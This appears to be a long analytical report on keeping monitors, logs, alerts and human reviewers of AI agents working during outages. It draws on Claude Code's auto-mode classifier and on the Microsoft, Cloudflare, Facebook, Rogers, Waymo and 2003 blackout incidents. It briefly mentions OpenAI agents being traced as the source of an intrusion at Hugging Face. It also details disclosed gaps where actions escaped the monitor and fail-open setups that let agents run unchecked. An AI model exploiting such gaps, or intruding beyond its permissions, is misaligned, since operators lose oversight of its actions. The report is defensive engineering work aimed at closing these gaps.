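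Reusing an earlier verdict also reduces the number of checks. In the November 2026 version, the classifier judges a command and the websites it names at the same time. Claude Code then compares each connection with the approved list and doesn't call the classifier again, so the command can keep working if the classifier fails halfway through. However, an approval stays in force after circumstances have changed, which matters little for a command that runs for a minute but more for one that runs all night.

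A person can also serve as the backup if the request has a time limit, so that the agent isn't left waiting when nobody answers. In auto mode, when Claude Code detects an attempt to delete something like the user's home directory, it shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal and denies the deletion if nobody responds. After three unanswered requests, it denies further attempts immediately until the user sends a new message.

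None of these arrangements can be relied on much until someone has tested it by deliberately breaking the monitor. Anthropic's test for its blocking setting is to leave the hook's script missing and ask the agent to run a harmless command. If the command runs, the hook fails open. The retailer could test its validation service the same way in a few minutes, once with the service switched off and once with it running but not answering, since the two failures can have different results.

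### When the monitor is a language model

A monitor that is a language model needs a model service, often the same one the agent uses. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, regardless of which model the customer has chosen for the agent, but in some set-ups it runs on the agent's model. As of September 2026, the classifier's calls also counted towards the customer's usage on many business accounts, so the agent and its monitor drew on a single allowance.

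Running out of a usage allowance does little harm, because the agent stops too. It is a bigger problem when only the classifier's model is unavailable. Anthropic says it tracks capacity per model, so Sonnet, which runs the classifier, may be overloaded while an agent on Opus, a larger model, works normally. The problem can last longer for a customer who rents models through Amazon. If the customer's account has access to the agent's model but not the classifier's, every check fails until somebody fixes the account. Auto mode fails closed, so both problems block work, whereas a fail-open monitor would let the agent run unsupervised.

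Anthropic has since tied the agent and its monitor more closely together. Since version 2.1.278, released on 19 September 2026, the classifier has run on the server by default, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website. Where this applies, the server reviews the agent's actions within the agent's own requests to its model. If a request fails, the agent gets neither a next step nor a verdict, so there are fewer ways for the agent to keep running while its monitor is down. But a mistake by Anthropic could now affect the check for many customers at once.

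An agent can still act briefly after a shared outage begins. If the connection breaks partway through the model's answer, Claude Code runs any tool calls the model had finished writing and continues from the results. It doesn't resend the request, because that might run the same calls twice. In auto mode, calls that still needed the classifier's approval shouldn't run while the classifier is down. An agent with a fail-open monitor would run them unchecked.

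An alternative is a monitor from a different company. Like a monitor in a separate cloud, it works only if the agent stops, or at least loses its riskier powers, when the monitor stops responding.

### Shared blind spots

Using a different supplier may also make the monitor less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, a risk that uptime figures don't measure. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent takes a harmful step once in 1,000 actions and its monitor misses 10% of harmful steps in general. If the two err independently, one harmful step gets through per 10,000 actions. But if the agent erred because it misread an instruction, a similar monitor may misread it too. If the monitor misses 60% of this agent's harmful steps, six get through per 10,000 actions. A monitor's general score can therefore mislead, and the company needs to know how often the monitor catches this particular agent's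 mistakes.

Researchers have begun to study whether models tend to make the same mistakes. Two papers from 2025 address this: *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, whose title states its conclusion.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that in simulated customer-service tasks, the most common violation for every model, whether from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This is an indirect reason to doubt that a second model from another company would be strong where the first is weak, though it doesn't show that the models got the same cases wrong, which is what would matter for a monitor. For amounts of money, a few lines of ordinary code that recalculate the refund would be a better check and wouldn't need a model service.

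The same tests point to two further problems for AI monitors. The models often got different results when they repeated an identical task five times, even with the setting for randomness at zero where the model allowed it. A monitor built on such a model could block an action on one attempt and allow it on the next. The newest models were also no better than earlier ones, and in some cases worse, at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on one of the two sets of tasks. A monitor that consults a person only when it feels unsure would sometimes be confidently wrong. (The tests measured agents at work on tasks, so a model with the narrower job of judging one action may do better.)

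The evidence for AI monitors has this problem too. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that auto mode seems to lead to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This is plausible, because people who approve hundreds of requests probably stop reading them. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade how severe the harm was in each. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10. But the sample leaves out sessions the pipeline failed to flag, and the grader was also a model. If the pipeline, auto mode's classifier and the grader all miss the same kind of harm, the study would miss it too.

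### Gaps that companies have disclosed

A monitor can also run normally but miss part of what the agent does. The period when Anthropic had no bioweapon filters running was a large gap of this kind, because the model kept answering throughout. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes smaller gaps and gives the version that closed each one.

Before version 2.1.178, the classifier checked a subagent's actions but not the task the main agent had given it. Until version 2.1.222, it didn't review messages between agents. Until version 2.1.236, a customer's general permission for one tool also exempted that tool's commands from the classifier. Before version 2.1.239, if a company's own policy check refused a request, Claude Code could resend it, sometimes to a backup model, before showing the refusal.

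The last of these concerns outages most directly. Switching to a backup model makes sense when the main model is down, but a program can treat a refusal as another failed request and resend the request to the backup. Claude Code now distinguishes refusals from failures and doesn't resend a refused request to any model. Any company that builds its own agent with a backup model has to do the same.

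Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these details, which let a customer work out what an older version didn't check. But they are scattered through long technical pages, and nothing in the product would have alerted a customer at the time. An overloaded classifier produces an error message, but there is no error when an action never reaches the classifier. The operator can find that gap only by comparing separate records of what the agent did and what the monitor received.

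## Logs and alerts

Comparing what an agent did with what its monitor received requires a record of both. The record of the agent's actions is usually its log, which the retailer would also need after an outage to work out which accounts to restore. An outage can delay the log, destroy part of it or silence the alerts that depend on it, and none of these failures stops the agent.

### From the agent's machine to an alert

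Suppose the agent deletes an account. Its program records the time, the agent's identity, the account and the reason for the deletion as a line in a file on the same machine. A program called a forwarder reads the line, keeps it in a local buffer and sends a batch of lines every few seconds to a collector, a server that receives logs from many machines. The collector sorts the records and passes them to a store. Once a minute, a rule checks the store for suspicious activity, such as more than 100 deletions in ten minutes, and alerts whoever is on call if it finds any.

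If the network fails, the forwarder holds the records in a buffer until the connection returns, so they arrive late but complete. If the buffer fills first, the forwarder has to discard either the newest records or the oldest. An overloaded collector may also drop records. The forwarder usually has to sign in, so trouble with its credentials can interrupt the log. Splunk makes software that collects and searches logs. If the software stops collecting from Microsoft 365 with an "authorization denied" message, Splunk advises customers to have it renew its token earlier.

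A log record that arrives late can fail to trigger an alert even if it reaches the store. If an alert rule searches for deletions dated within the last ten minutes, and deletions from noon arrive at three o'clock, no search will find them. Searching by arrival time solves this, but three hours of ordinary deletions arriving together may then look like a sudden burst.

### Five hours of storage

Suppose the retailer runs a fleet of agents that writes 2 gigabytes of logs an hour and has 10 gigabytes of local storage. If the connection to the collector fails, the storage fills in 10 ÷ 2 = 5 hours, after which the fleet loses records as fast as it writes them. In a twelve-hour outage, it would write 24 gigabytes and lose 14 of them, or 58%.

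A forwarder that discards the oldest records would keep the last five hours and lose the first seven, including what the agents were doing when the outage began. One that discards new records would keep the first five hours, and nobody could tell what the agents did after that. The first five hours are probably more useful for finding out what went wrong, but the retailer needs the whole log to restore the right accounts.

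If the fleet halves its pace as soon as the connection fails, the storage lasts ten hours. If it keeps working at full pace and stops after four hours, it loses no logs and has 2 gigabytes left to record the shutdown. The retailer could also log less about each action. Agents' logs are bulky because they include the model's text. If the record of actions alone made up 5% of the total, 10 gigabytes would last 100 hours at full pace, but reviewers would often not know why the agents acted as they did.

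Alerts also continue to arrive late after the network recovers. After a five-hour outage, the forwarder has a backlog of 10 gigabytes, and the fleet is still writing 2 gigabytes an hour. If the collector accepts 4 gigabytes an hour, the backlog takes 10 ÷ (4 − 2) = 5 hours to clear. If the forwarder sends the oldest records first, the record of a deletion made just as the connection returns takes two and a half hours to reach the store.

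Some buffers are far smaller. MySQL's *Agent Backlog* describes a database monitoring program that can hold 10 megabytes of data in memory when it loses contact with its server. That is enough for up to 40 minutes of data from one database, or four minutes from ten. After that, the program drops data.

### Microsoft, September 2024

Buffers on Microsoft's own machines overflowed in this way in September 2024, and customers lost security records while the services they were using stayed up. The company had changed its forwarders to deal with a limit in its logging service. According to its review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, the new version could gradually lock up if its upload address changed rapidly during an upload. The forwarder then stopped uploading but kept collecting records and saving them on its own machine, and restarting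 it sent them on. But if the local storage had filled before the restart, the forwarder had already overwritten its oldest records, which could not be recovered.

The fault began late on 2 September and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024). By 19 September the company had a workaround, restarting the forwarders or their servers. Gaps in some logs, including Entra's sign-in records, lasted until 3 October. If a retailer had checked those records and found no sign-ins by its agent on a given day, it could not have told whether the agent had been inactive or the records were missing.

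Microsoft's preliminary review describes the logs as partly incomplete but doesn't give the share of records lost. The final review was only for customers' administrators. Cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), a copy of the public part of the notice, dates the final review to 3 October, four weeks after Microsoft found the fault. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and received no notice.

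### Cloudflare, November 2024

Cloudflare's loss of logs two months later began with a mistake that its engineers noticed and reversed in under five minutes. On 14 November, they were adding a new kind of log to the service that sends customers their logs. A bug gave the forwarders a blank configuration, as if no customer had asked for any logs.

Cloudflare (2024) explains that the forwarders had a failsafe: if their configuration was missing, they would fail open and send every customer's logs. This is a sensible rule for logs, since surplus records do less harm than missing ones, but Cloudflare had introduced it when it had far fewer customers. The next stage of the pipeline keeps a separate buffer for each customer's delivery job, and the extra logs raised the number of buffers about fortyfold, to 40 million. That stage had its own protection against such a surge, but Cloudflare had never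 configured it. The buffering system became so overloaded that engineers could not interact with it normally and had to reset and restart it completely.

For about three and a half hours, Cloudflare failed to send customers roughly 55% of their logs, and those logs are lost. Cloudflare normally sends 4.5 trillion logs a day, so the loss comes to around 360 billion.

Cloudflare regularly tested what would happen if a data centre or network link failed, but it had not regularly tested whether the pipeline could handle the load created by its own failsafe. A company with AI agents could easily make the same mistake with a rule to log everything in full detail if the live monitor fails. The extra records would arrive when the pipeline may already be in trouble, so the rule needs a limit on log volume and a test at full load.

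### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

Records can also arrive intact and produce no alert. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had been working without alarms for most of the afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm software had apparently stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up until the input buffers overflowed.

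The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements for a while and passing them to neighbouring utilities. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays one by one. But the system had no alarm for this failure, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the software transferred to a backup server, still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a straight line at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

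Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff to the server failures, but the staff didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its start-up checks confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm software, which was still frozen. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. By then three major power lines had failed after touching trees. Other organisations had been phoning with warnings, and an operator had dismissed one report of a line fault because his own screens showed no such fault.

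A full restart of the control system would have fixed the alarms. The staff discussed one but decided against it because it would have left them with even less information while the grid was precarious. Anyone deciding whether to restart an AI monitor during an incident may face the same tradeoff.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from NERC, the industry's reliability body, cautions against blaming the blackout on the alarm software or a tree when people had made the decisions that left the grid exposed. This is fair, and it applies to the alarms as well, since someone at FirstEnergy could have made a phone call at 14:54.

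### Telling a quiet system from a broken one

The simplest remedy is a heartbeat. The agent's machine sends a short record every minute, even if nothing has happened, and a separate program raises an alert after, say, three minutes without one. An agent deleting one account a second could delete about 180 before that alert. The alerting program has to run outside the pipeline it checks and have its own way of reaching people, or it may fail at the same time as the pipeline.

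Sequence numbers reveal smaller losses. If the agent's program numbers its records and the store receives 4,017 followed by 4,020, two are missing. The numbers also help identify duplicates, which occur when a forwarder gets no confirmation and sends a batch again. If the most recent records are lost, the gap appears only when a later record arrives.

A test event checks the whole route. The retailer could run a harmless program every morning that simulates deleting 101 dummy accounts, and confirm that the person on call gets an alert. The table shows the likely result of each method, assuming the heartbeat travels with the other records.

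| Failure | Heartbeat | Sequence numbers | Test event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine loses its connection | Reveals it | Reveal any loss after reconnection | Reveals it, if sent from that machine |
| An overloaded pipeline drops some records | May miss it | Reveal it | May miss it |
| The alarm software is running but stuck | Misses it | Miss it | Reveals it |
| One kind of event stops arriving | Misses it | Reveal it, if the source numbers all its events | Reveals it, for that kind |
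| The program never records the event | Misses it | Miss it | Reveals it, for that kind |

The last two failures can persist for months. From 17 February to 17 November 2025, some of Entra's sign-in records failed to reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that raises alerts about suspicious sign-ins. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft told customers about the problem in March 2026, more than three months after deploying its fix. The original records were still in Entra, so customers could have found the gap by comparing the two products' record counts.

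Such a comparison doesn't help if the record was never created. Datadog Security Labs' *Copilot Studio logging gaps* reports that some changes to the settings of AI agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio were not recorded in the activity log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The researchers found the gaps by changing settings and then looking for the records, a test any customer can run.

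Checking a log against a second count can reveal missing records only if the count doesn't depend on the same log. Microsoft's 2024 fault also lost records from a service that signs software, and the company billed customers too little because it based the bills on the incomplete log. Comparing the bills with the log would not have revealed the missing records.

### Records that burned with their site

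On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries away from the computers and into the basement when one sparked. The fire burned out a server room and halted all 709 government systems at the centre, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the country's national AI strategy committee. Full recovery took 95 days. Officials initially put the number of affected systems at 647 and corrected it to 709 on 9 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

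The fire directly destroyed 96 systems. Asia Business Daily reported that one of them, G-Drive, held 858 terabytes of officials' working files and had no backup, so the government judged it difficult to recover. A ministry source quoted in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* said G-Drive was too large to back up. The other 95 had backup copies of their data but no standby server ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Their records could therefore survive but remain inaccessible for weeks.

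State auditors later found that weak backup and recovery arrangements had made the damage worse, and the manual was on a PC, according to the headline of 김 (2026), *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The government now wants its most important systems to recover within an hour of a disaster, according to 최 (2026), *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. A log store that recovered that quickly would be back well before the retailer's five hours of local storage ran out, but if recovery took 95 days, the fleet would have to send its records somewhere else or stop.

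An agent's log is small enough to keep in more than one place. At 2 gigabytes an hour, the retailer's fleet would take about 49 years to fill G-Drive. A copy in another region would survive a fire, except for any records not yet copied, but other failures may affect both copies. For example, Cloudflare lets customers send their logs to several destinations, but in November 2024 all those copies would have passed through the same overloaded buffers. Cloudflare also offers to send logs directly from each of its servers, but most customers decline because so many separate deliveries are complicated and expensive to handle.

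Records held by another party protect against more, including a mistake by the company running the agent. The model provider may have a record of the agent's requests, and the database's owner has its own list of deletions. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion through its own monitoring and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. But outside parties see only their part of the work and may delete their records sooner than the retailer would like. Sending them the full log would mean sharing customers' data.

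### Cutting the power before the log is saved

A record can be lost even after the agent's program has written it. Operating systems commonly keep new data in memory for some seconds before saving it to disk, and a buffer like MySQL's exists only in memory. If an operator cuts the power to stop an agent, the records most likely to be lost are those of its last actions, which are probably why the operator cut the power.

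The program can guard against this by logging each deletion before carrying it out, forcing that entry onto the disk, and adding a second entry afterwards. If the power fails in between, the log shows a planned deletion with no recorded result, so somebody knows to check that account. Forcing an entry onto the disk takes a little time, which hardly matters at one deletion a second but would slow an agent that makes thousands. It also doesn't help if the disk itself is lost, as happened with the Datadog machines that were replaced in 2023.

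An operator who has a minute could close the gateway in front of the database, let the forwarder send its remaining log entries, and then cut the power. If the agent can still do harm by some other route, waiting for the log isn't worth the risk. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what to preserve when somebody interrupts an AI system.

### Acting without a record

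If the log forwarder is cut off but still has room in its buffer, the agent's actions are still recorded, so harmless work can reasonably continue. Deletions are riskier if the live monitor relies on the log store.

The case for stopping is much stronger once the buffer is full, because unrecorded deletions are hard to find and even harder to reverse. An agent that has misread its instructions could make thousands of them. The retailer could halt deletions when the storage is 80% full, which takes four hours, and let the agents keep searching for duplicates with a shorter log.

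The main objection is that a logging failure could then stop everything else. Cloudflare's five-minute mistake would have stopped agents for hours, and few companies would accept stopping for a month because of a fault like Microsoft's. As with a broken monitor, the choice depends on how much harm a stop would do. A hospital might keep its AI running and have staff take brief notes on paper, while the retailer could manage without its AI for a few days.

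The rule also depends on detecting missing records. In Microsoft's case, programs could write their logs as usual, but records were lost later, in the forwarder. An agent that checked only whether it could write to its own disk would have carried on. The store would have to send back the number of the last record it had saved, so that the agent's program could suspend deletions when the store fell, say, an hour behind. With this check, a fault that Microsoft took more than two days to detect would have halted the retailer's deletions within about an hour.

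## Human reviewers and emergency communications

Suppose the retailer's monitor detects at two in the morning that the agent is deleting accounts far too quickly, and alerts the engineer on call. Before most of the accounts are gone, her phone has to ring, and she has to sign in, open a screen that shows what the agent is doing, and perhaps ask a colleague whether the accounts really are duplicates. She also needs the authority to stop the agent.

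These requirements can fail together, because the phone, the company chat, the dashboard and the sign-in page may all use one network. The door to the server room may also check badges over it. Authority is the easiest to protect, because the retailer can give it to the on-call engineer in advance. If she needs a director's approval first, she also needs a way to reach the director.

### Facebook, October 2021

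On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check available capacity cut every connection in Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. Auditing software should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers. These servers stop advertising their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, because this usually means that their own connection is faulty. The rule makes sense when one site is in trouble and the others can take over. This time every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so they all stopped advertising their location, and nobody could find the DNS servers even though they still worked.

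Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the network was down, and many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS. The company's out-of-band access was also down, though its account of the outage doesn't explain why. CircleID's *Numerous lessons we can learn from the Facebook outage and its mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that people were "just sort of standing around" and couldn't open other companies' tools.

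Facebook therefore sent engineers to the buildings. Getting in took extra time because the security is strict, and the routers are hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes*. Facebook considers slower recovery a worthwhile tradeoff because the same security protects it every day and outages like this should be rare.

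That is a reasonable choice for a social network, which mostly stops when its network does, but it is riskier for AI. Because the machines still had power, an agent whose model, tools and data were all in one of those data centres could have kept working while the engineers were outside trying to get in.

### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, an outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers cut off phone service to its own engineers as well as its customers. At 4:43 am, staff upgrading the network deleted a filter from some of its routers. Those routers then flooded the core of the network with more routing information than it could handle, and the core crashed within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

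Rogers repaired its equipment through a management network that ran over the same core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that staff working remotely could not reach the management network and that the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they struggled to contact each other.

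| Time since the outage began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 47 minutes | The incident manager started a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Rogers' technology chief told rivals Bell and Telus about the outage and warned of possible cyberattacks |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reached the operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notified the companies that run the 911 network |
| Nearly 5 hours | Rogers sent rivals' SIM cards to its remote sites |
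| About 14 hours | Engineers identified the cause |
| 26 hours 17 minutes | Rogers had gradually restored service |

The diagnosis took so long partly because engineers couldn't initially get the error logs from the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and engineers first concentrated on undoing the wrong one.

Rogers had initially classed the upgrade as high risk. After the first phases went well, the company's risk software downgraded the sixth phase to low, so the change that caused the outage went ahead without laboratory testing or extra approval. A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by reducing human review after a run of harmless actions. A hundred correct merges of duplicate accounts are weak evidence that the agent's first bulk deletion will be correct.

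Suppose the retailer had been in Toronto, with Rogers as its only telecoms company and its agent and database in an American cloud region. The agent would have kept working while the staff lost phone service and their connection to the dashboard. At one deletion a second, it could have deleted 7,620 accounts in the time Rogers' own staff took to reach their operations centre. An engineer could have found another company's connection sooner, but if signing in required a code by text message, the engineer's phone would have had no service to receive it.

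### Out-of-band access

Out-of-band access is a way to reach a system without using the network and services the engineer is trying to repair. In a simple setup, a small device plugs into a router's maintenance port and has its own connection from another telecoms company. Rogers' management network wasn't out-of-band because it depended on the core network. The company has since built a physically separate management network, added connections from other providers and given everyone on its incident teams a rival's SIM card. In July 2025, it told the regulator that it had implemented all of Xona's recommendations, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage.

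An engineer overseeing an AI agent needs a separate connection, an emergency account that works without the usual sign-in system, and a laptop with the right software already installed. DNS may be down, so she also needs the IP address of the gateway in front of the database. She should have her colleagues' phone numbers on paper. Two telecoms companies may use the same cable into a building, so a satellite or mobile connection may be a better backup than a second fixed line.

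A backup can fail because the main route is only partly broken. Because Rogers' radio masts stayed on while its core network was down, many customers' phones didn't switch to a rival's network for emergency calls. An alerting system that turns to its backup only when the main connection disappears could fail in the same way. Sending serious alerts by both routes every time is safer, though the engineer will usually get each one twice.

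Facebook's out-of-band access failed when engineers needed it, as did Cloudflare's in 2023, so the retailer has to test its own. It could disconnect the office network and ask the on-call engineer to stop a harmless test agent. Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated the loss of its backbone. These drills still helped engineers restore services gradually. Power use at some data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged them. Rogers' drills had not revealed that staff lacked backup phones. Xona recommends exercises that go beyond talking through a scenario.

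An out-of-band route, like an emergency account, is useful to intruders, so it should let people stop agents but not start them or change their instructions.

### Waymo at dark traffic lights

Even if reviewers can still sign in and talk to each other, an outage may give them far more work than usual. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. This resembles an approval step for an AI agent, except that the car's software determines when to send the request.

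According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent human reviewers so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street for an answer. The power failure also disrupted mobile networks. A company spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* said that local connectivity problems had delayed some confirmations.

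In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. There were nearly two stops for every car, so accounts that describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, including those from SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), overstate the number.

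The city's emergency services were already busy. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) puts that day's 911 calls at 3,978, compared with an average of 2,785. Few of the calls concerned Waymo, but between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation.

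Firefighters standing beside a stalled Waymo car knew what it should do, but they also lacked the authority to take control of it and might have to wait for someone at the company to answer. Firefighters first try hand signals, then try to reach Waymo through the car's speaker. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that they can drive it away.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Many of the cars were presumably still waiting for help or trying to park. The city cautions that it can't fully separate problems caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout, and that staff were too busy to record many incidents.

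City officials were dissatisfied with Waymo's response. Mayor Daniel Lurie wanted a direct line to the company, according to KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. KQED reported that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, though the official summary lists that ratio among the details Waymo would not disclose.

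Waymo also changed its software to give cars more information about power failures, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It therefore shortened the queue partly by having cars request confirmation less often. That may well be the right change, since the confirmations dated from an early, cautious stage and the cars had crossed thousands of dark signals. But Waymo's account doesn't give how often remote workers had corrected a car. A company needs that figure before it removes checks in response to a backlog, because it would show how much safety the checks added.

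The December fix has not prevented every kind of jam. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Waymo cars got stuck again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that the company said several had run out of battery in heavy traffic. This jam had a different cause, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would now handle a blackout.

### A two-hour surge and a 20-hour backlog

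Suppose a company's reviewers can clear 600 cases an hour and normally receive 480. During an outage, its AI agents hit more errors and escalate more cases, so 1,800 arrive each hour for two hours. The backlog grows by 1,200 an hour and reaches 2,400. When arrivals return to normal, the reviewers can clear only 120 more cases an hour than they receive, so the backlog takes 2,400 ÷ 120 = 20 hours to clear.

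If reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, a case that arrives at the end of the surge waits four hours because 2,400 others are ahead of it. A case that arrives ten hours later, long after the outage has ended, still waits two hours.

| Situation | Backlog after two hours | Further time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,400 | 20 hours |
| Reviewers can clear 700 cases an hour | 2,200 | 10 hours |
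| Reviewers work at half speed during the surge | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| Nobody can review anything during the surge | 3,600 | 30 hours |
| Agents send no new cases after the surge | 2,400 | 4 hours |

Increasing the reviewers' capacity by a sixth halves the recovery time, since it nearly doubles the spare capacity. Pausing the agents helps even more and needs no extra staff, but the company goes without their work for four hours. The company could also pause them during the surge, if the stop controls still work.

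Having reviewers work faster is a worse solution. If the company has 20 reviewers who normally spend two minutes on each case, they would have to cut that to 40 seconds to keep up with the surge, and they would probably start approving cases without reading them properly. The records would then show that a person had approved every action, which could be more misleading than a visible backlog.

Reviewers can take the riskiest cases first. If a tenth of the cases are serious, 180 serious cases arrive each hour during the surge, well within the reviewers' capacity. The less serious cases wait longer, but delaying a minor change rarely matters. As with a failed monitor, the cases have to be sorted by a simple method, such as a fixed rule that puts deletions ahead of searches.

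A time limit on each request keeps the queue short, but if the system refuses expired requests, about 2,400 actions don't happen, and agents that try again add to the surge. If it approves them instead, those actions go ahead without review during an outage, when mistakes may be more likely.

### The outages of November 2026

Many companies coordinate their response to an incident by using email for alerts, a chat program for discussion, and a shared folder for emergency procedures. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's versions of all three were disrupted at the same time.

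Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the Windows set-up on the servers that direct traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft could normally have handled this combination, but because of the defect, the servers stopped responding. The disruption affected Teams, the file services SharePoint and OneDrive, and Defender, a security product. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) reports that it lasted just under a day for some customers.

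If the retailer used these tools, its agent could have kept running on AWS that day while the alerts went undelivered and nobody could open the shutdown procedure. A phone call from a separate alerting service and a printed copy of the procedure would have solved much of the problem. Chat is harder to replace because everyone has to know in advance which backup channel to use.

The next day, a router problem in Arkansas disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug* (Deutscher, 2026). Holding planes on the ground limits how many flights controllers must handle with poor information. This is much like pausing the agents while reviewers catch up,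 though far more disruptive.

No evidence links either outage to AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to the recent failures. But Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that these were ordinary cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. Intelligence officials ruled out cyberattacks and pointed to companies patching software on a much larger scale. AI has found many of the flaws that need patches, so it may indirectly raise the risk of outages, but that is a theory about the general trend and doesn't explain these two outages.

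They also don't show that outages are becoming more common. Walker writes that weekly problem reports in the United States reached their highest total in a year, but there had been only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

### When the people fixing an outage rely on AI

Microsoft's list of disrupted services also includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant. An engineer who normally uses Copilot to find a procedure or summarise an email thread could therefore have lost both the assistant and email. Little public evidence yet shows how often this slows repairs, but engineers who use AI assistants every day are likely to turn to them in an emergency.

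The choice of supplier matters for the engineers' assistant as it does for monitors. If the assistant and the retailer's agent run on the same model service, an outage of that service usually stops the agent too, and the engineers have to clean up without help. If they run on different services, the assistant may fail while the agent is still deleting accounts, but it will probably be available when the agent's service fails. An assistant from a second company, or a smaller model on the engineer's laptop, would cover more of these cases.

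But no assistant can make up for missing information. At Rogers, engineers initially had no error logs from the routers, so an AI would have had to guess too. A capable assistant might have noticed that the deleted filter was a more likely cause than the change engineers first tried to undo, but only if someone could have reached the assistant without Rogers' network.

Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot get less practice flying by hand, and studies in aviation and medicine have linked long reliance on automation to weaker performance without it. The same could happen to engineers who have AI write their commands, though the size of the effect may differ. An engineer who has stopped an agent only by asking an assistant to do it may not know which command to type or how to check whether it worked.

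AI can also use up reviewers' time before an outage begins. Walker reports that engineers write code much faster with AI, and that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. Suppose similar growth raises the normal load in the earlier queue from 480 cases an hour to 570. The reviewers still keep up on an ordinary day, with very little idle time. But they can now clear only 30 extra cases an hour, so a backlog of 2,400 would take 80 hours.

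The retailer can measure how much it depends on the AI assistant by running a drill with the assistant switched off. If the on-call engineer stops the test agent in 3 minutes with the assistant and 40 minutes without it, an agent deleting one account a second would delete 2,220 more accounts in the extra 37 minutes. Printing the exact stop command on a page and practicing a few times a year would probably remove most of that delay.

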